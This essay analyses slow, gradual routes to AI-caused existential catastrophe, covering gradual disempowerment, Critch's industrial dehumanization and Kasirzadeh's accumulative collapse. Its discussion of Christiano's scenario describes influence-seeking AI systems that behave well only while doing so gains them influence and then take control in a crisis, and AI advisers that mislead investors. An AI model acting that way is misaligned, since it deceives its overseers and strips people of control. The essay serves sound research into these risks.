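# Slow, Global and Unavoidable: Ways of Describing Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

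## What a slow, global and unavoidable AI catastrophe would be

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could ruin humanity without attacking it. People would lose their incomes, their influence over government and the institutions that look after them over years or decades, as AI systems took over the work that had made people necessary. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with a sudden takeover by AI systems that pursue their own goals. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats the gradual accounts as a new class of scenario with serious gaps.

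Suppose firms in a country replace one kind of worker after another with AI, each time because the AI is cheaper and better. Output grows every year. The displaced workers find other jobs at first, then worse ones, and eventually none. The state loses little revenue, since it now taxes the owners of AI systems instead of wages. Elections still take place, but ministers rely on AI advice that nobody in the ministry can check. The owners of data centres and automated factories outbid farmers for land, power and water. The shops still have food, but a growing number of people cannot afford it. When these people protest, they cannot halt production by striking because they have no jobs, and nobody in office knows how to change course.

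Most of this picture comes from Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument for gradual disempowerment, which covers the economy, culture and the state. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, gives the simplest version of the political step, which is that governments respond to citizens because they need them and will respond far less once growth comes from machines. The hunger needs a separate argument, because people could lose nearly all influence and still eat well.

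### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom kept the word "existential" for dangers that are both global and terminal, those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

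Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, divided such catastrophes by the kind of future that people can no longer escape. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, listed a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep extinction and irreversible collapse, and for AI they name the remaining end state permanent human disempowerment. Their definitions are strict, and each asks for different evidence:

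- **Extinction** means that no living human remains. A process that killed billions and wrecked every government would still fall short. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so the argument needs some further mechanism that reaches the survivors.
- **Collapse of civilization** is existential only if the survivors can never rebuild enough of what they lost. That they have failed to do so by some date, even after centuries, does not prove that they never will.
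- **Permanent disempowerment** means that people survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but have lost meaningful influence over where civilization goes, along with any realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to machines is not enough, so long as people can still take them back.

The country in the opening picture is disempowered without a totalitarian regime. This differs from the "world in chains" that Ord described in a 2019 talk, where such a regime is determined to perpetuate itself. Ord's finer typology can include such a country. In the EA Forum's summary, a dystopia may be wanted by some of its inhabitants, by most or all of them, or by none. A world that drifted into ruin through many separately sensible decisions would be of the last kind.

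Sienicki and Sienicki also write out the probabilities, which helps to show what people leave out when they think only of disasters. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilization, let E be any of the three end states, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The first term covers the familiar route, a great disaster followed by a failure to recover. The last term covers existential outcomes that happen without such a disaster first, such as gradual disempowerment. Anyone who estimates AI risk by asking only how likely a disaster is and how likely we are to recover from it has set the last term to zero, usually without saying so. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in the formula, and it gives no reason to think the last term is large, but it does show that any value for that term, including zero, needs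 an argument.

### Three separate claims

The phrase "slow, global and unavoidable" packs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

*Slow* means that the process takes years or decades and has no single decisive moment. If a junta seized the world in a week and then let its subjects dwindle for two centuries, the catastrophe would be long but not slow, because the seizure would be the decisive moment. In a slow catastrophe, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, there may be no discrete point at which a consensus recognizes that things have gone wrong. Such a process might not stay slow. Jedlička expects people to see the change coming and fight over it, which could turn a gradual process into open conflict, or reverse it, well before AI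 reached the abilities that the scenario requires.

*Global* means that no region is left from which humanity could recover. A large asteroid would do this through its physical effects alone, but a change in how economies work would not, because countries adopt technology at different speeds and under different governments. A state that kept people in charge of its farms, army and ministries would be a refuge, which the claim rules out. Anyone defending the claim therefore has to explain what would happen to such states. Their neighbours might outcompete them, buy them up or conquer them, or they might give in and adopt AI too. Either way, the claim depends on the strength of an argument about competition.

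*Unavoidable* has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, no actor can stop the process alone. A firm that refuses to automate, for example, goes bankrupt, and others automate anyway. This is a coordination failure, where each party does better by acting alone and everyone ends up worse off as a result. In the strong sense, nobody can stop the process, even by acting together.

The spread of farming shows the difference. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that hardly anyone would have chosen it, because early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. But farming fed more people on the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over territory, so foragers had to move, die or take up farming. No band could have stopped this alone. The change was also unavoidable in the strong sense, because Stone Age people had no means of making a worldwide agreement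 to stop it together. But the means available to people change over time. Assadi writes that such competition could in principle be halted today by a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or defences good enough that a community can safely ignore its rivals. The strong claim is not established while any of these remains possible.

"Unavoidable" is also different from "irreversible". An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so people cannot undo it afterwards, but they may be able to prevent it beforehand. Whether they can depends on the date, since a process may be quite easy to prevent in one decade and impossible to prevent in the next. Writers on gradual risk do not always distinguish the two. Jedlička cites one author who foresees a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy, and another team whose model of runaway AI progress assumes no external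 disruption apart from limits on resources. Such a model cannot be used to show that the outcome is unavoidable, because it excludes people's attempts to prevent it.

### Where older definitions put slow cases

Slow catastrophes were part of the subject from early on, though in an unusual form. Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential risks into four categories. In a *bang*, intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", meaning life well beyond present human limits. In a *shriek*, people reach posthumanity but in a very narrow and undesirable form. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have almost disappeared.

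Slow AI catastrophe fits Bostrom's category of "whimpers" in one respect. His main example is competition that erodes values. Selection favours whoever devotes all their resources to reproducing and spreading, and whatever else people cared about disappears. He warned that such a process could be difficult or impossible to stop once it begins, and that preventing it from starting might be the only feasible defence. Near-term decisions therefore matter even if the loss takes a very long time.

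But a whimper can happen only after humanity has become something greater, and the people in the opening picture never get that far. If they live on without influence, their fate is closest to a crunch. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs and did not want them to dominate anyone's thinking. If the people slowly die out, no category fits well. Their end is too slow for a bang and too complete for a crunch, and it is a whimper only if the AI economy that outlives them counts as a posthuman civilization.

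Ord's definition fits a slow catastrophe even less well, at least on its face. In *The precipice* he defines a catastrophe as a "single decisive event" and expressly excludes a combination of events that is bad in total. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this passage as the clearest statement of the conventional view and contrasts it with what she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse.

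Ord is less strict elsewhere, and Convergence Analysis collected passages in which he counts slow cases. He dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the disaster comes much later. He would also count an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress as an existential catastrophe, although nobody would suffer that day. His definition therefore allows any delay between cause and effect, but it seems to require a moment that settled the outcome.

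A slow AI catastrophe might well have a last year in which people could still have turned back, but it is much less clear that anyone could identify that year, then or later. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They place the catastrophe at the start of the regime and not at the eruption, because once the regime had taken over, it was only a matter of time until something killed everyone. By the same reasoning, the catastrophe in the opening picture was the loss of any power to prevent the hunger, and the hunger came afterwards.

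The same authors prefer to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. This definition works well for partial losses, such as a regime from which there is a slight chance of escape, but less well for gradual ones, because it still requires an event. If each year removes 5 per cent of the remaining expected value, no single year looks like a catastrophe, yet about 79 per cent is gone after thirty years. Treating the whole thirty years as the event is probably the sensible repair, but then the definition no longer helps anyone decide when to raise the alarm.

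### Analogies, scenarios and models

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, fast or slow, so much of the case for the risk rests on analogies, scenarios and formal models. People often fail to distinguish these kinds of argument, which can be wrong in different ways.

An analogy reasons from a known case to an unknown one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of the argument. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. The support this gives varies enormously, depending on whether the similarities bear on the causes at work in each case. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because matching equations govern both. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might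 be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But having a moon does little to make a planet habitable.

People are not very good at choosing analogies on that basis. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a point about a situation that paralleled the plot of a popular film they had seen. 70 per cent drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30 per cent did when just the underlying relations matched. People looking for historical precedents could easily do something similar and think of a vivid one before an apt one.

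A scenario is a story in which each event is supposed to be possible given the events before it. It can show how a catastrophe might come about and expose a step nobody had thought through, but it does not establish how probable the whole chain is. It is usually weakest in what its author assumes will not change. Jedlička mainly objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, economic and political losses reinforce each other, while nobody organises, votes for a ban or riots with any effect.

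A formal model turns assumptions into equations and derives what follows. If the derivation is sound, the only doubt left is about the assumptions. The model is judged by whether it explains and predicts the data, not by its likeness to another case. Kasirzadeh points out that data on unprecedented risks are scarce. In discussing why economists neglect human extinction, the Australian Treasury (2026) mentioned a further limitation of economic models: the standard tools suit marginal changes, risks that can be priced, and outcomes within a familiar range. An economy that does not need human work is outside that range.

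A historical comparison is of little use until we can say what in the new case corresponds to each part of the old one, which causal step must carry over, and which difference, if real, would make the comparison fail.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels for AI risk, offers the British East India Company as a template for losing control without a coup. The Company began as a chartered trading firm and ended up ruling much of India, with its own army, taxes and laws. In the comparison, AI systems correspond to the Company, and today's governments to the Indian states it subordinated. The comparison depends on the principle that whoever performs the working functions of a state, such as collecting its revenue, ends up governing it, which is at least plausible for AI. But the Company used its army to win battles, and it was a single organisation that could plan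 and pursued its own profit, whereas gradual disempowerment is supposed to need neither force nor a planner. The comparison therefore lends some support to the idea of a slow takeover by an organised actor, but very little to the idea of a drift that nobody directs. It also covers only one subcontinent, so it doesn't support the claim that the catastrophe would be global.

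## The argument that people could lose control gradually

The idea that people might lose control gradually, without anyone directing the change, is older than today's AI systems. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, began with the gap between what people care about and what they can measure. Police can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones, and investors can see a portfolio's value more easily than the control over resources it brings. Trial and error improves whatever people can measure quickly, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors would grow richer on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. People would notice some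 of these problems and correct the measures, until the corrections became too complex for them and they left that work to AI systems too.

Only half of the essay forecasts slow decline, though people often cite the whole essay as such a forecast. In the other half, training produces some systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to get it. These systems behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off so many failures at once that society cannot recover. Christiano has since shifted his emphasis towards sudden loss of control. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts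 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview that month with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows progress, which is a forecast of capability rather than takeover. The 2019 essay is therefore a poor guide to what Christiano expects now, though much of the gradual argument started there.

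Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. In January 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dropped that condition. They argued that people could lose control even if each AI system did roughly what its operator asked. That summer they presented a version of the argument, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The argument has six claims:

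1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
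4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In the end they may not be able to keep themselves alive, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

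Nothing on the list requires an AI to disobey, deceive anyone or conspire with other AIs.

### Why dependence on people matters more than votes

People exercise explicit control when they vote, choose what to buy or go on strike. Implicit alignment needs no such decisions, because those in power depend on people and have to meet some of their needs even without caring about them. A factory owner has to keep workers healthy enough to turn up, a general has to feed the army, and a government that wants tax revenue in twenty years has to pay for schools.

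Implicit alignment matters most to the argument, because much of the effect of explicit control depends on it. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the customers have money, and most of them get it from wages. Elections also depend to some extent on people being needed. A government that loses one leaves office partly because the officials, police and soldiers it would need to stay in power might refuse to help. If AI does all of this work, people may keep all their formal rights but find that using them has little effect.

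Some critics think the first claim is too generous to institutions, since companies and bureaucracies were overriding people's wishes long before AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges wars and pollution but points out that people have on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. That is a fair defence of the claim, but it doesn't show that dependence on labour was the reason for these gains. Slave plantations also depended completely on labour. Dependence gives the powerful a reason to keep people alive and working, but people needed other things, such as votes, laws and scarce labour, to get much more than that.

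The second claim is therefore more secure as a claim about a minimum level of welfare than as an explanation of modern prosperity. The argument needs only the claim about the minimum to support its worst outcome, but it needs more to show that people would also lose a decent life. Evidence on either point is indirect, because no large society has ever run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues say this is why implicit alignment is so hard to notice.

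### The economy

In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of the income from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of the spending on it. This income and spending form a loop. Firms pay people to produce things, people spend the money on what they want, and firms produce more of those things to earn that money.

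Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. AI could end this pattern because it may be able to do the new tasks too. As wages fell, a growing share of spending would come from firms and governments buying chips, electricity, land and the services of other AI systems. Producers would increasingly serve these buyers. Data centre operators would outbid farmers for land, for example, without anyone having to decide that food matters less.

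Workers also bring their own judgement to a job. An accountant may refuse to sign false accounts, and a clerk may bend a cruel rule or tell a journalist about it. A company that replaces them with AI systems loses this check, and may then pursue profit much more single-mindedly, including by harmful means. This applies the fourth claim to business, as does Christiano's example of firms that profit by manipulating their customers. But it depends on how companies build their systems. An AI accountant could also refuse to sign false accounts, and more reliably than a frightened employee, if the law or its developer required it.

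The people who began handing control to AI would not feel that they were losing it. In a story from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt them too. Some years later, a board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal power to overrule its systems, but it has learned not to use it.

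The most common objection to the economic part of the argument is that whoever owns the AI would still be rich. If wages fall to nothing, the income that workers used to receive goes to shareholders, who can spend it too. Consumer spending might hardly fall, though it would come from fewer people. Several AI safety researchers have asked for a believable story in which these owners lose their purchasing power, and they expect extreme inequality or a seizure of power by a few people instead. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, offers a rough personal guess, with no calculation behind it, that catastrophes of the kind the paper describes are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Critics commonly rank the risks in this order.

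The objection challenges the step from "most people lose influence" to "humanity loses influence", which is part of the sixth claim. Defenders reply that ownership means little when shareholders cannot follow what their company does, as with Christiano's misled investors. They add that people who own part of today's economy may not own part of the future one, since growth may come from new firms whose shares are not on sale. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, so it is only as secure as the state.

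These answers show how owners could lose out, but not that all of them would. Large shareholders would have the best advice available and strong reasons to ask whether they were about to lose control. Even if only a few thousand of them kept it, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered, however bleak life was for everyone else. The economic argument therefore makes a good case that most people could lose their influence, but a much weaker one that everybody would. A stronger case for that would also have to draw on the other two systems.

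### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as evolving. Ideas, customs and stories spread from person to person, and those that spread well become common, whether or not they are true or good for anyone. The damage used to be limited because ideas lived in human minds, so an idea that harmed its hosts badly enough tended to die with them. For example, a sect that forbids its members to have children has to keep finding converts to survive, and one that tells them to kill themselves soon dies out.

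AI weakens this limit because ideas can now spread without people passing them on. AI systems can write articles, choose who sees them, discuss them with one another and train on the results. They can do this faster than any human culture has changed, and AI companions can also spread ideas in private conversations. A belief that made people lonely, childless or passive could keep spreading for as long as AI systems kept repeating it.

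The part about culture is probably the weakest of the three. The old limit on harmful culture was never strict. Tobacco smoking kills a large share of the people who take it up, but slowly enough for them to pass on the habit, and it has lasted for centuries. The new culture also still depends on people to some extent. A media company makes addictive videos because human attention is worth money to it, and once people have no money to spend, their attention may not be worth capturing. Critics also doubt that media could leave everyone too confused to notice they were getting poorer. This objection applies to the third claim as it concerns culture, and it mostly succeeds against the idea that culture could disempower people by itself. But the argument needs only the much weaker claim that culture would make people slower to agree on what is happening and what to do about it.

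### The state

A state needs taxes, soldiers and officials. Until now it has had to get all three from its people, and they have been able to ask for something in return.

AI could supply substitutes for citizens' taxes, for soldiers and for officials. On taxes, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend much less on taxing their citizens. Similarly, a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have a strong reason to look after those companies and little financial reason to look after anybody else. Soldiers can refuse orders, so a ruler who tells troops to fire on a crowd can't be sure they will. An automated army would remove that doubt. The officials who apply a policy can decide how harshly to apply it, whereas an AI system would carry it out as written, in every case and without delay.

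Pensioners are a problem for this part of the argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. If a large group can live well on political power alone, perhaps everyone could. But workers also have an interest in supporting pensioners, because they have parents and expect to grow old. The officials who pay pensions and the soldiers who uphold the constitution share this interest as ordinary citizens. The example therefore shows that votes can protect people who don't work in a country where others do. It doesn't show how well votes would protect people if almost nobody worked, which is the situation the third claim is about.

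A country that wrote a guaranteed share of AI income into its constitution while its workers still had leverage would enter the period with much stronger explicit control than one that waited. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures, such as progressive taxes on AI revenue, so they don't think the outcome is settled.

### Could people's own AI systems protect them?

Many researchers think the most convincing objection to the whole argument is that AI advisers could help people keep control. If alignment works, and everyone has an adviser that is loyal to them and far more capable than any lawyer or economist, people could ask it whether they are losing control, and it would tell them. It could also negotiate for them, manage their savings and watch the government. A shareholder or minister who learned that a new arrangement would leave them powerless would choose a different one out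 of self-interest. This objection challenges the third claim, because people could lose their role as workers but keep their influence through their AI systems. It also makes the final loss of influence in the sixth claim look avoidable.

One reply is that most AI systems don't serve individuals in this way. Companies build them, and companies and governments deploy the most powerful ones. A system that faithfully serves an institution also passes on the institution's faults. For example, an AI adviser controlled by a government might identify the need to reform that government but decline to help people do it.

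Another reply is that good advice does not solve problems that people can only solve together. One of the paper's co-authors has compared our position to that of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives, who are honest and do their best, but other people in the city want the land. Those people make the city rich while the representatives spend their time looking after monkeys, so the representatives lose a little influence every year. Eventually, even the monkeys with index funds sell their land and go broke paying rent. The co-author isn't certain that the story applies, because it is unclear whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

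Much of the argument depends on whether human oversight has a one-off cost or a continuing one. Suppose groups that insist on oversight hold half the world's resources, and groups that don't hold the other half. If oversight costs the careful groups a fifth of their resources once, their share falls from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent and stays there. If it instead slows their growth to 8 per cent a year while the others grow at 10 per cent, their share falls to 29 per cent after fifty years and 14 per cent after a hundred, and keeps falling. Critics of the argument tend to expect a one-off cost, because a loyal AI can run a company as fast as a disloyal one and needs its owner only to decide what the profits are for. Proponents expect a continuing cost, because an organisation that stops to consult people will lose to one that doesn't. Nobody has measured this cost for AI systems as capable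 as the argument assumes.

Loyal AI therefore seriously weakens the argument, but only if alignment works, ordinary people have access to systems about as good as their rivals', and keeping people in charge brings little disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues show that alignment alone would not be enough. Whether it would bring about the other two conditions is still disputed.

### How loss in one system speeds loss in the others

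The fifth claim matters because, if it is true, people can't rely on one system to fix trouble in another. Otherwise, the state could tax and redistribute if wages collapsed, and the public could turn against a state that stopped responding to it. But companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of their money on lobbying and advertising to keep the state and public opinion on their side, and the policies they win will make them richer. A public that spends its days with AI companions and AI-written news may also come to see the arrangement as normal, which would leave politicians no reason to change it.

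Loops like this don't always run away, and a little arithmetic shows when they do. Say that people's influence in each of the three systems would fall by *a* points a year if the others stayed as they were, and that each point lost in either of the others adds another *k* points. If all three fall at the same rate *L*, then

L = a + 2kL, so L = a / (1 − 2k).

With *a* at 2 points a year and *k* at 0.1, the loss rises only to 2.5 points. With *k* at 0.25, it doubles to 4. As *k* approaches 0.5, the yearly loss grows without limit, so in practice influence collapses within a few years. If losses in one system lead people to resist in the others, *k* is negative, and at −0.25 the yearly loss falls to about 1.3 points. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *k* is above zero but don't estimate its size, and Jedlička complains that their scenario leaves out resistance. The fifth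 claim implies that gradual loss would be harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the loss would speed up until people had no influence left.

Losses could also happen together because they have the same cause. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that people are wrong to treat the two as separate issues. People get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and acting in politics. An AI that is better than people at every job will probably be better at those things too, so it would be strange if people became unemployable and still did well in politics. On this view, unemployment is only the most visible part of the loss, and an AI that kills everyone on purpose is an extreme case of an ordinary pattern in which more capable agents with other goals get more of what there is.

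Grace allows that unemployment could come without extinction, if AI cared about people in the right way, and that a very capable system could exterminate people who all still had jobs. These exceptions show how much her argument depends on the premise that people will build AI agents and fail to give them the right goals. Kulveit and colleagues do not need that premise, and without it the link between unemployment and extinction is much weaker. A world in which nobody works but AI systems do as their owners wish may be horribly unequal, but at least the owners would be alive. A rise in unemployment is therefore not evidence for extinction unless one also has evidence about the AI systems' goals. Grace still gives a good reason to expect losses in the economy, politics and culture to arrive at about the same time, even if the loops between them are weak.

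### From counting for less to going hungry

Disempowerment is relative when people stay well off but have less influence, and absolute when they cannot secure basic needs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a similar division by Bales, who separates disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future, from incapacitation, where they undermine people's ability to get what they want. Bales also lists domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people. The gradual argument does not involve domination, so it needs another explanation of how people who are well off could become unable to secure basic needs.

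People whose share of output is shrinking can still grow richer for a long time if output grows fast enough. If keeping everyone alive takes 10 per cent of today's output, an economy ten times as large could do it with 1 per cent, provided that food, water and shelter cost no more than they do now. But their prices could rise, because AI companies would compete for the same resources. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels, and AI companies might pay many times what any farmer could. People without wages would live on savings, dividends and benefits. As rents and energy prices rose, they would sell what they owned, including land, and then depend on benefits alone. The state providing those benefits would no longer need them as taxpayers, soldiers or officials. By then 1 per cent of output might be a trivial expense, but somebody would have to choose to pay it, and a firm or country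 that did would grow slightly more slowly than one that did not. This argument does not establish that wages would fall so low, which is a question for economic models.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the sixth claim, because it requires everyone who could pay the small cost of keeping people alive to refuse, or to have lost the power to pay. Charity from a few rich people, or from a single well-run state, could support a great many people. But those people would have no influence, and no way to demand support if the charity stopped. Absolute disempowerment is perhaps better described as a danger that relative disempowerment exposes people to than as its next stage.

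Not everyone agrees that losing relative power is bad. Replying to Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argued that groups such as aristocrats have often lost relative power as economies grew, and that few people now regret it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that if AI systems were aligned and better at deciding, it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a more moderate version, in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI.

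These objections apply only to the claim that the result must be an existential catastrophe, not to the first five claims. They are right that handing over decisions isn't a disaster in itself. But a handover that people chose and could reverse is very different from one they drifted into. By the standard of Sienicki and Sienicki, a permanent loss of influence is an existential catastrophe even if everyone has enough to eat and parliaments still meet. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to think that people's influence over the future matters only as a means to comfort.

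### Critch's route to extinction

AI researcher Andrew Critch has given the most specific account of how a gradual loss of control could kill everyone. In this scenario, which he calls extinction by "industrial dehumanization", companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can supply each other with everything they need. The machine economy can then grow without human workers or customers. Industries that serve people, such as farming, healthcare and education, shrink relative to it. People die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict, or some mixture of these.

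Critch thinks people would allow a gradual loss of control because some of them wouldn't mind it. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to accept AI as a successor to humanity, and to grow more powerful through the process until they die as well. He says he has met many such people, and that they make up more than 1 per cent of AI developers and perhaps as many as 10 per cent. He bases these figures on conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, so they show that the attitude exists in the field but can't reliably measure how common it is.

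In 2024, Critch gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would arrive before the end of 2029. He gave a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first such systems and die out as a result. Most of this risk fell before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He added a 50 per cent chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, for a total of 85 per cent. Four-fifths of this second risk would become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, and the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. By these estimates, if humanity got past the first danger, it would still have about a 77 per cent chance of dying out from the second (50 out of the remaining 65).

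Critch presents the figures as his own judgement and says he would like people to change the outcome. The figures are useful mainly for showing that by gradual he means ten or twenty years. His mechanism also has a gap that is easy to miss in the figures. The other 90 per cent or more of people would start with nearly all the money, votes and weapons, and almost all of them would oppose their own extinction. A minority that wanted to replace them would have to outgrow them before the majority reacted. So Critch's argument, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, requires that keeping people in charge be a continuing disadvantage, and his also requires this disadvantage to have its effect within about a decade.

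Another objection is that weapons might kill people before the economy starves them. An economy that could run without people would have extraordinary technology, including much better means of killing. Engineered diseases, for instance, may be far easier to make than to stop. If so, a person or an AI system would probably use such a weapon, on purpose or by accident, long before the slow loss of food and land killed everyone. Critch concedes that if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control over an AI system is the likelier cause, and he attributes only later deaths to industrial dehumanization. But he doesn't explain why a world full of such weapons would last until the 2040s without anyone using them.

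The objection mainly weakens the last part of the sixth claim, where disempowerment ends in extinction, and especially the idea that this would happen slowly. If the objection is right, few people would die of gradual starvation, because something faster would kill them first. The rest of the argument is much less affected. People who had already lost their wages, their leverage over the state and their say in how AI is used would find it hard to prevent a war or a takeover, so a gradual loss of control could make a sudden catastrophe more likely even if it killed no one directly.

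## Systemic failure: small harms that add up to a collapse

Gradual disempowerment would leave people poorly equipped to prevent a war or a takeover, but a society that AI had weakened enough might collapse without either. In *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh gives the fullest account of how this could happen. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

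The disruptions are familiar and include deepfakes, invasive surveillance, leaks of personal data and the loss of jobs to automation. Researchers usually class these as ethical or social risks, because each is limited or recoverable. Kasirzadeh argues that people might recover from any one of them but not from all of them together, much as many small emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a changed climate. In her terms, a decisive catastrophe needs one extremely powerful AI system. If she is right, an accumulative catastrophe could come from many ordinary systems, without superintelligence.

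### From a disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh's method comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She divides a collapse into four stages. It begins with an initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model or a mistaken trade on a stock exchange. The disturbance then spreads through a network to whatever depends on the part that failed. It grows as it spreads, because one AI system may treat another's faulty output as fact and build on it, or because the disturbance can travel round a loop and return larger. In the last stage, the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

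Most disturbances never reach the last stage. When a bank's payment system fails, for example, customers wait while engineers fix it. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why AI would let more disturbances get that far. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, offers several. AI connects systems that used to be separate, so a fault in a model that controls irrigation could disrupt the rest of a food system. Many organisations also use similar technology, which makes cascades worse, and optimising a system with AI can make it less resilient.

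Much of this rests on an older theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which Chin (2025) draws on in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. In a complex system whose parts act on one another quickly and directly, minor failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, even if each part seems to be working as intended. Perrow based the theory on cases like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It explains quite well how a plant can fail, but it may apply less well to a civilization, which has no single control room and much looser connections between its parts.

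### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment, the "perfect storm MISTER". It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

First, AI assistants and recommendation systems manipulate people with propaganda that is tailored to each person and adjusted as the person reacts. People who have fallen for it once become easier to fool again, and public debate hardly works any more. People who can't tell real messages from fake ones are also easy targets for criminals, which adds to the insecurity. Hackers break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use them together to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.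 Documents lose their value as evidence because fakes look just as real.

Insecurity gives governments a reason for more surveillance, and democracies adopt it as readily as dictatorships. Citizens resist, governments watch them more closely, and trust falls further. A government that few people trust is less able to deal with economic destabilization. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. A universal basic income is not enough, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and AI trading systems amplify swings in the markets. Rights infringement makes these problems harder to correct. People who know that AI systems are watching them keep their objections to themselves, so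 their governments hear less about what is going wrong.

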